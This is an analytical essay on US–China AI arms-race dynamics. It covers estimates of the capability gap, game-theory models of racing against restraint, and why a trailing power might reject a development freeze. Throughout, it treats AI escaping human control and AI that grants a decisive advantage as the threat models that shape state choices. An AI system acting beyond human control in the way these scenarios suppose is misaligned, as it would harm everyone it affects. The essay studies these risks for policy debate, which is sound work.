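# Arms-race dynamics when the leading and trailing powers both see AI as existential

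## The leading power, the trailing power and the gap between them

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up their development of advanced artificial intelligence because each fears what a rival could do with a lead. Two fears can turn the outcome into a question of survival. One is subordination, the loss of independence a state expects if its rival wins. The other is loss of control, in which AI acts against human interests, nobody can stop it, and both powers are ruined together. The competitors rarely start level. The leading power is the state ahead in AI capability, the trailing power is the state behind, and the gap is the distance between them, which researchers often give in months. (Some papers call the leading power the frontrunner and the trailing power the laggard or follower.)

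In 2026 the United States leads and China trails fairly closely. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking developers to slow, but not halt, their most advanced work so that safety measures could keep up. He wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects pull ahead. President Donald Trump would not accept even a limited slowdown. He rejected new guardrails and dismissed the existential warnings as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

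Beijing refused for a different reason. State-owned China Daily called the appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. In the same week, a Chinese standards body warned that AI might develop faster than people can control, so Beijing did not refuse out of indifference to the danger. The mood had not changed by December, when Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

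The two answers conflict over whether the gap should remain. A freeze, meaning a limit that stops both powers where they stand, would preserve it. Amodei accepts slowing down only if the United States keeps its lead, and China Daily's whole objection is to the United States keeping it. Parity, meaning equal capability or an agreement that brings it about, would remove the Chinese objection but violate the American condition.

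### What the two states race for

The most visible prize is the model, the trained system that writes code, proves theorems or finds holes in software. Models depend on computing power, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run them. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and the difference in resources is large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

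States also race to use AI to speed up AI research. Specialists call the extreme form recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps build a better model, which helps more with the next one. Both Amodei's essay and the Chinese standards body's September framework name it as a concern.

This possibility is the main reason a lead of a few months might matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's AI capability doubles every twelve months on some scale relevant to research. A seven-month lead is then worth a factor of 2^(7/12), or about 1.5. Now suppose that above a certain level AI does so much of the research that the doubling time drops to three months. If the leading power crosses that level seven months before its rival, its capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5, by the time the rival gets there. With a doubling time of one month, the same seven-month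 lead would be worth a factor of 2^7, or 128. At some multiple the lead might become a decisive advantage, large enough for the leading power to impose its will on the other, though nobody knows what that multiple is.

The arithmetic assumes that gains compound without constraint and stay with the leading power, and there are reasons to doubt both assumptions. Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments, so a limited supply of hardware may slow them down. Rivals can also copy gains through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and avoids much of the development cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Its report is a political document, and Beijing calls such accusations unfounded. If the committee is right, the leading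 power's advances also help its rival, and a lead of months gives less advantage than calculated for as long as the copying continues.

### How wide the gap is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of this index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

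A second comparison by Epoch AI, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, separates open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. It overlaps with the comparison by country because several of the strongest open models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, are Chinese. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index. This rule is generous to open models, since one counts as level if it beats the older frontier model in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

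Tests of hacking skill give a similar range. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, put the lag of the leading open models at 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched an American model from February on short, separate tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks against a whole network. UK AISI warns against extending the result to other capabilities. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and dated 16 October, is a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

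US government testers found a longer lag when they looked more broadly. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and placed it about 8 months behind the leading American models. Developers could not have seen the questions for two of the nine in advance, which matters because companies tune their models to public tests. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

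Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 seems to contradict all of this, but it measures the gap in score rather than time. The performance gap has "effectively closed", according to the passages in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Models from the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, and in March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7%. A small difference in score can still take a long time to make up. Epoch's eight points are about 5% of a frontier score near 159, yet Epoch counts them as four to six months. The percentage also depends on where a scale has its zero, which is a matter of convention. Months are more useful for an argument about races because they measure how long the trailing power needs to reach the leading power's current level, at least if it keeps up its past speed.

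The measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, immediately ranked third in the world on a general ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well short of the best American models. In a simulated network attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. When asked to build working attacks on 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases.

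### Why a gap between models is not a gap between states

All these figures compare products at release, but a state can have access to more capable systems than its companies sell. Epoch notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, which hides part of the American lead. Unreleased Chinese models would similarly hide part of China's capability.

Two states with equally good models can also be far from equal if one has ten times the chips, because it can run many more copies for research or other work. Open release makes the gap harder still to measure. When a Chinese company publishes its model's weights, Americans can use them too, and the House committee finds that such models are already used across the US economy. A state also needs factories, armed forces and supply chains to turn a capable model into national power. The Straits Times cites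 expert estimates that China controls roughly 80% of several critical layers of the hardware supply chain for humanoid robots.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that Americans make too much of such things. She argues that many of them do little for frontier AI but leave Washington feeling that it is losing a race in which it is months ahead on benchmarks. When she visited the capital and asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Her correction seems right for predicting who will build the strongest model next. But a state that fears subordination still has reason to look at the wider list, because a rival can impose terms with its army or economy, but not with a benchmark score. Governments also act on the gap they perceive, even if they misjudge it. VOA reports Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official,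 as saying that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief affects Beijing's choices.

### Why both may race when both would rather stop

Game theory gives a compact way to describe the clash. A payoff is a number that ranks how good an outcome is for one side. A side's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other side's choice. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

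In the table below, each power either pauses or races. The leading power's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for finding the equilibria.

| | Trailing power pauses | Trailing power races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Leading power races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The leading power does best to pause if the trailing power pauses, since 4 beats 3, and to race if the trailing power races, since 2 beats 0. The trailing power likewise does best to match the leading power. The table therefore has two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race, and both sides prefer the pause. They can still end up racing, because the worst result for either side is to pause while the other races.

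The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this trap, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. They respond, and the first state may end up worse off, although nobody wanted a conflict. Jervis held that the dilemma is sharpest when attack has the advantage over defence and when a state cannot tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, since a data centre looks the same from outside whether its model is patching software or breaking into it. Export controls are a current example of the dilemma. Qian met people in Washington who wanted stricter controls so that the United States would feel safe enough to slow down. In Beijing, China Daily treats the same controls as part of a campaign to hold China back, which gives China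 a reason to go faster.

Mistrust is only part of the problem. The table values a joint pause at 4 for both powers, but the trailing power may value it less. Suppose it values a joint pause at 1 because it expects a freeze to leave it permanently inferior. Racing is then its best response whether the leading power pauses or races. The leading power's best response to racing is also to race, so a joint race is the only equilibrium. Reassurance cannot help, because the trailing power would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause. A leading power that places a similarly low value on parity will refuse it for the same reason. Much therefore depends on how each power's fears lead it to rank the four outcomes.

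### What "unstable" can mean

Writers on arms races often call them unstable, and the word covers at least three different problems.

The trouble may lie in what each side believes about the other. In the original table, let p be the probability one side gives to the other side pausing. Pausing is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2, so pausing is better only if p is above two thirds. If both powers are 70% confident that the other will pause, both hold back. If a scandal or a rumour lowers that confidence to 60%, both race, although neither the technology nor their aims have changed. The joint race is also an equilibrium and is hard to leave, so the pause is the less stable of the two.

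The payoffs may also keep changing. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth within about two months as American companies released new models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the Chinese lag could widen to as much as nine months as Washington tightened access to chips and moved against distillation. A bargain that suited both powers at a gap of four months may suit neither at nine. The response window, which is the time a state has to answer a breakout before it loses its position, can change too. A breakout is a secret resumption of development during an agreed pause. If capability doubles every twelve months, a month of undetected work adds about 6% to it. If capability doubles every three months, the same month adds 26%, and inspectors who were quick enough at the slower pace are now too slow.

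A race can also reward whoever attacks early. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling illustrated this with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. In an AI race, the equivalent of shooting would be sabotaging or striking a data centre, which is more tempting if the victim could not recover in time to retaliate. More trust might calm the householder and the burglar. It would do less to calm a state convinced that its rival will soon be too strong to resist, because that state fears the rival's future power, whatever its present intentions.

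## Two things "existential" can mean, and the game each produces

How a state ranks the four outcomes of a race depends on which disaster it fears. Only the loser is subordinated, and moving faster makes a state less likely to lose, so a state that fears subordination has reason to speed up. Loss of control ruins both powers, whoever wins the race. If haste makes loss of control more likely, a state that fears it has reason to hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds war as a third danger, because a state that sees its rival pulling ahead may fight to stop it.

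### How a state can hold both fears

A government can fear both losing control of AI and being dominated by a rival, and still decide to build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will develop superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The example treats these two endings as equally bad. A state that puts its own survival first will build, because a 10% risk of ruin is better than a 20% risk, even though the 10% is a risk to all of humanity.

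Much depends on treating loss of control and subordination as equally bad. If the whole 20% is a risk of subordination, and loss of control is more than twice as bad, the same state should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton would have put the ratio well above two. Discussing the chance that the first atomic test would vaporise the atmosphere, he said that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", taken literally, means the opposite, that subordination is worse than death. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who reason this way might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

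In general, racing lowers the risk of subordination and raises the risk of losing control. Racing is worthwhile if the fall in the first risk, multiplied by the harm of subordination, is larger than the rise in the second, multiplied by the harm of losing control.

Researchers disagree about how much racing raises the risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. They reason that if a race to AGI doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the probability that a system is safe after t years of safety research as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is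 the rate at which researchers learn. With an invented λ of 0.5 per year, halving the research time from two years to one lowers the chance of safety from 63% to 39%, which raises the risk of disaster from 37% to 61%.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need the most advanced systems to study and to use as assistants, so slower development would slow their research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this misses much of the problem, because laws and international agreements take time however good the models are, and a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

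### Three games

Three ways of ranking the four outcomes produce games with standard names.

| Game | One player's ranking, best first | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | both race |
| Stag hunt | both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | race alone, both restrain, restrain alone, both race | one races and the other restrains |

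In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. Both players therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma. The pause-or-race game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 is a stag hunt.

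Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. A player who is sure that the rival will race therefore gives way.

### The RAND model

A small model can turn one of these games into another. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a slower baseline strategy and an accelerated strategy that gives less priority to reducing risk.

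Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller payoff B, so A − B is the penalty for coming second. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents loss of control and other shared catastrophes.

This example uses invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 25% for x. If both countries stay at baseline, each expects half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 minus c, where 8 is three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2. Its rival expects 4 minus c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 minus c. In the table, the first country's payoff is listed first, and only c varies.

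| Choices | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both baseline | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| First accelerates, second baseline | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| First baseline, second accelerates | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A power that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival stays at baseline, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. When c is 3, accelerating against a baseline rival yields 5 instead of 6, so joint restraint becomes an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt.

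The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2 and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, when c is above 2. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain in the race from accelerating while the rival does not.

The joint race remains an equilibrium at any value of c. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 6 − c by accelerating and 4 − c by holding back. The rival has already exposed it to the danger, and holding back doesn't reduce that danger. But a larger c means a country needs less trust in its rival to hold back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which here is 2/c. That threshold is about 67% when c is 3 and 20% when c is 10.

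Nobody knows how large c is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The model also assumes that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. Abraham and colleagues note that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose one accelerating country lowers each side's payoff by 1, but two lower it by 4. Against an accelerating rival, a country now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by accelerating. Against a baseline rival, it still gets 7 by accelerating. The game is now chicken, and a state that expects its rival to race does better by letting it win. Whether a second racer adds that much danger is an empirical question, and the answer could matter as much as the size of the danger itself.

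#### What repeated choices add

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each can now threaten to accelerate if the other does. Both hold back until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate for good.

In the prisoner's dilemma where c is 1, suppose that in a round without AGI each country gets 1.5 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping to the deal is worth 19.5 over the whole game and cheating is worth about 15.1. At a 50% chance both are worth 7.5, and above that cheating is worth more.

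Repetition can therefore sustain restraint even when a single choice would lead to a race. This works only if each country can detect the other's cheating and restraint benefits both enough while they wait. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI comes closer, because a country that cheats and wins in the same round never faces it.

Both versions give the two countries the same payoffs, odds and beliefs, so they cannot show a leading power and a trailing power reasoning differently. This limits how well they apply to the United States and China. If both countries chose the same speed, one that started seven months behind would not have an even chance of winning, and only a model with unequal players can account for that.

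### Which game are the powers playing?

Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of those who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed and put their survival first. They argue that these premises also make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its independence might attack. If no war came, the winner might lose control of its system. If it kept control, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power over their own country, and might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

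In this analysis, both powers would rather not build superintelligence if each could trust the other not to. The illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. Even highly imperfect inspections could give that much confidence.

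The earlier example requires much more trust. In it, the United States faces a 10% risk of ruin if it builds, so it should wait only if it is more than 90% confident that China will not build. The two calculations differ because the example assumes that building first removes the Chinese threat, while in the table a state that races against a racing rival gets almost as little as one that surrenders. How much trust a state needs before it holds back therefore depends on whether racing would protect it, which may differ between a state close to success and one that is years away.

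Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. After setting out the dangers, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.

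That change does not alter the ranking, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and racing is still the better choice against any fixed choice by the rival. They argue against racing because they think a state can influence its rival's choice. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state races. Racing is then worth 1, while restraint is worth 3 times the probability that the rival responds with restraint, so restraint pays if that probability is above one third. If racing were still worth its original value of 2, the probability would have to be above two thirds. The rival must also be able to see the restraint and have time to respond, which is impossible in a model where both sides choose simultaneously.

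Robin Young reaches a similar conclusion in *Who's Driving?* (2025). Abraham and colleagues group it with these two papers as work on when cooperation is both desirable to each side and stable. They cite Young on how adversaries who recognised a shared danger accepted restraint in nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

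#### The case that racing is dominant

Tan argues that even the prospect of a huge disaster will not stop a race once it is under way. In this model, the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost and may win a prize. The state that waited gets little or nothing if the system is safe, but both states suffer the disaster equally if it is unsafe.

Suppose the chance of safety is 50%, and the payoffs are 10 for the prize, −1 for deploying and −20 for a disaster. Deploying first is worth 5 − 10 − 1, or −6. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −10. Each state expects a loss either way but prefers to deploy first. If the disaster's payoff is −200, the values are −96 and −100, and deploying first is still better by 4. The size of the disaster doesn't change this difference because the risk is the same either way. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected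 loss, and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not attack can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more it deters. A state that waits in the AI race lacks that safety, because its rival's mistake would destroy it too.

Fear of losing control can become a reason to hurry. Suppose a state gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's 40%. Going first then lowers the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 2 if the disaster is a loss of 20, and 20 if it is a loss of 200. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If each state believes it is the more careful of the two, both have this reason to hurry, though at least one of them is wrong.

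The argument is sound if the rival is certain to deploy. But it compares only going first with going second, and it leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0, and a state that chooses to deploy will be first. If the harm from the disaster is 20, the state should hold back when it sees more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. If the harm is 200, a 4% chance is enough. A worse disaster therefore strongly deters deployment, as long as joint restraint is a real possibility.

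Tan writes that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas his own takes the rival's acceleration as given. In both models, a country should accelerate if its rival does, so the dispute is mostly about whether the rival's choice is still open.

Rendall and colleagues think it is. They do not see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which seems unlikely for a state committed to a race. But public behaviour is weak evidence of secret plans, and what each government believes about the other matters more here than what outsiders can see.

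### Whether winning brings a decisive advantage

The penalty for coming second is largest if the winner gains a decisive advantage. If coming second in the RAND example were worth 8 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone would drop from 2 to 0.5, and the game would be a stag hunt even with c at 1. Anyone who doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage therefore has a reason to expect restraint to work, even if they think loss of control is unlikely.

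Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive advantage. AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since other states could match gradual gains or intervene once they saw where those gains were leading. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to obey that rival.

A sudden leap in AI capability may not be enough to dominate a rival that is close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe capability as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that reaching some level gives a state power over everyone below it, even those one level down. But the advantage may instead depend on distance, so that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but perhaps not one at level 29.

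The trailing power can also try to keep the gap small by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would stop a determined, well-resourced state. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three and expected that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. But a power that steals a model still needs the skill and the chips to use and improve it.

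Analysts are just as divided over whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Some fear that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing could get through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in work that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, doubt that states can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast factories can make them.

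These doubts are persuasive if the lead is a few months and AI progresses at ordinary rates. They are weaker for a system far beyond human intelligence, because nobody knows what it could invent. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

A state could also lose much of its independence to a rival that lacks a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as the capability to dominate the world. Superior cyber weapons or control of an essential technology might be enough to force concessions. But this kind of defeat is less final, because the losing state could find allies and might eventually catch up. It therefore has less reason to risk everything to win.

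If AI can give one side a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more worrying. Katzke and Futerman argue that the sudden leap needed for such an advantage would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control. A system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. In the RAND model, the prize (A − B) and the danger (c) would then rise together. The trust needed for restraint depends on their ratio, so doubling both would leave it unchanged, and a larger prize makes restraint harder only if it grows faster than the danger.

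## Why a trailing power may refuse limits on development

A trailing power can take the dangers of AI seriously and still refuse a freeze. Its argument has five premises:

- A freeze keeps the gap.
- The gap decides which power prevails.
- The leading power keeps the means to restart faster when the freeze ends.
- The leading power's warnings about danger may be a device to hold its rivals back.
- Subordination is worse than the added risk of catastrophe from racing.

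If the claims about the gap and the restart are true, a freeze would probably leave the trailing power subordinate to the leader. The other two premises concern the danger of refusing a freeze. The trailing power may discount the warnings and expect racing to add little danger, or it may fear subordination enough to race even if the danger is large.

### What a freeze preserves

A freeze by definition preserves today's gap, so the trailing power should compare that gap with the one it would face after years of racing. If progress speeds up, a gap that stays the same in months grows as a multiple of capability. A trailing power that races and stays seven months behind could therefore end up much further behind in capability than it is now. A freeze would prevent this, so the trailing power would lose ground by accepting one only if it could have shortened its lag by racing.

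If only the leading power halted development, the trailing power could catch up, though perhaps slowly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge to its rivals. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because diffusion fades as the gap narrows.

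A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the follower at first gains one month of progress per month, 0.81 from diffusion and 0.19 from its own research, and that diffusion shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. When the gap is g months, the follower's speed is 0.19 + 0.135g. It falls to about 60% of its original speed when the gap is three months, and to 19% when the gap closes. Closing the whole gap takes ln(1/0.19)/0.135, or about 12.3 months.

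A state in this position depends on its rival for most of its progress. If it took the lead, it would have nobody to copy and would advance at about a fifth of its former speed. It has little hope of winning a race, so it gives up less than it may think by accepting a freeze.

### Whether the gap decides who prevails

Roussel and colleagues model two states that race or pause. The gap between them and the size of the winner's advantage are separate variables, and a long lead threatens a rival's independence only if that advantage is large.

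An essay in Lawfare argues that no one can win a military AI race, because dangerous capabilities will keep accumulating with no end point. It also argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, who copy and reverse-engineer the results. If that is right, a trailing power has less to fear from limits that freeze the gap. But Washington is already trying to stop distillation, and a cautious government in Beijing would not let its independence depend on copying that its rival wants to prevent.

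### What happens when the freeze ends

Some proposals for a pause include a date for resuming development. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes one such proposal, Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A trailing power would have to consider where it would stand in 2040 as well as in 2035.

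If the agreement stopped new models but let both powers keep adding chips, the leading power's advantage in chips could grow or shrink considerably in those five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading power starts with ten times as many chips and doubles its stock every year, while the trailing power increases its stock by 50% each year. After five years the leading power would have about 42 times as many. If the growth rates were reversed, it would have only about 2.4 times as many.

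The fear of a faster restart is therefore a strong objection to a freeze on models alone if the leading power can build or buy chips faster, but a weaker objection to an agreement that also limits computing power. A trailing power that expects its own chip industry to grow quickly might even welcome the delay.

### Warnings from a rival

A warning from a competitor invites suspicion, as China Daily's response to Amodei showed. Feng (2026) reports in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* that Chinese leaders are similarly suspicious of American calls for nuclear arms control, which they believe are meant to constrain China's military. This is a journalist's account of their views, and it does not show that they think the same about AI.

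Amodei runs a company, but a foreign government may not separate an American company from the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to trample other countries, cites research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. However, the idea that the warnings are a coordinated device is hard to square with President Trump calling them a hoax.

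A rival's warning about the dangers of AI can be true even if it is self-serving. Suppose a trailing power puts the chance of serious danger at 30%, and thinks its rival would warn with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. After a warning, it should raise its estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. If it thought the rival would warn with only 10% probability when the danger was not real, it should raise its estimate to about 79%.

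Warnings are more persuasive when the speaker gives something up. Amodei proposed slowing down only as far as the American lead allows, so the United States would give up little of its position. A leading power that stopped first and let its rival gain on it would be more convincing. The trailing power can also investigate the danger itself, and distrust of the messenger is a reason to do so rather than ignore the warning. A Chinese standards body has already warned that AI could escape human control.

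### Three trailing powers

Whether racing lowers the risk of subordination at all depends on how the trailing power expects to fare.

The numbers in the table below are again invented. Losing control counts as a loss of 100 and subordination as a loss of 60. A freeze leaves a 40% risk of subordination and a 5% risk of losing control, for an expected loss of 29. Racing raises the risk of losing control to 15% in every case.

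| What the trailing power expects | Risk of subordination if it races | Expected loss if it races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch up | 15% | 24 | Race |
| To keep its distance by copying | 40% | 39 | Freeze |
| To fall further behind | 70% | 57 | Freeze |

Only a state that expects to catch up has a reason to refuse a freeze, even if subordination is counted as a loss of 100, the same as losing control. The expected loss under a freeze is then 45. Without a freeze, it is 30 for a state that catches up, 55 for one that copies and 85 for one that falls behind.

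Governments may not know which row applies to them. In 2026 China could find evidence for more than one, since the UK AISI tests pointed to a narrowing lag and Ahmed's report to a widening one. A government that has closed part of the gap may expect to close the rest, though that is harder if most of its progress has come from copying.

Weak experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

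Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often when both sides had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). There was much clearer evidence that players tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. The risk in this game fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behind in a race treat a danger they share with their rival.

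### When the side behind gives up

A state that is far behind may stop competing without any agreement. Economists have studied this possibility in patent races, where companies spend money on research and the first to succeed wins the patent. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, modelled two players competing for a prize they could not divide. They found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival, and that any effect of competition on the winner is limited to the first stage of the race. This is what one would expect if the other player soon stopped being a serious threat.

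The same economists added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In the main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both increase their efforts as the gap narrows. A wide gap discourages the follower but does not necessarily make it quit. By this logic, competition is most intense when the rivals are level, and a large American lead might make it less intense than a small lead would.

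Experiments only partly support this. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), a laboratory test of the 1987 model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and that a widening gap did not bring the race close to a monopoly. Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025) found that players made the most effort on average when tied. The evidence that equals race fiercely is thus better than the evidence that the side behind gives up.

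States that see AI as existential also have more reason to persist than companies do. Suppose competing costs 10 and the prize is worth 100 to a company. The company should give up once its chance of winning falls below 10%. If the prize is national survival and worth 1,000, a state can justify the same cost until its chance falls below 1%. Even the second-best model is useful to an economy or an army, so a trailing power that abandoned the attempt to reach superintelligence first would probably continue to develop AI for other purposes.

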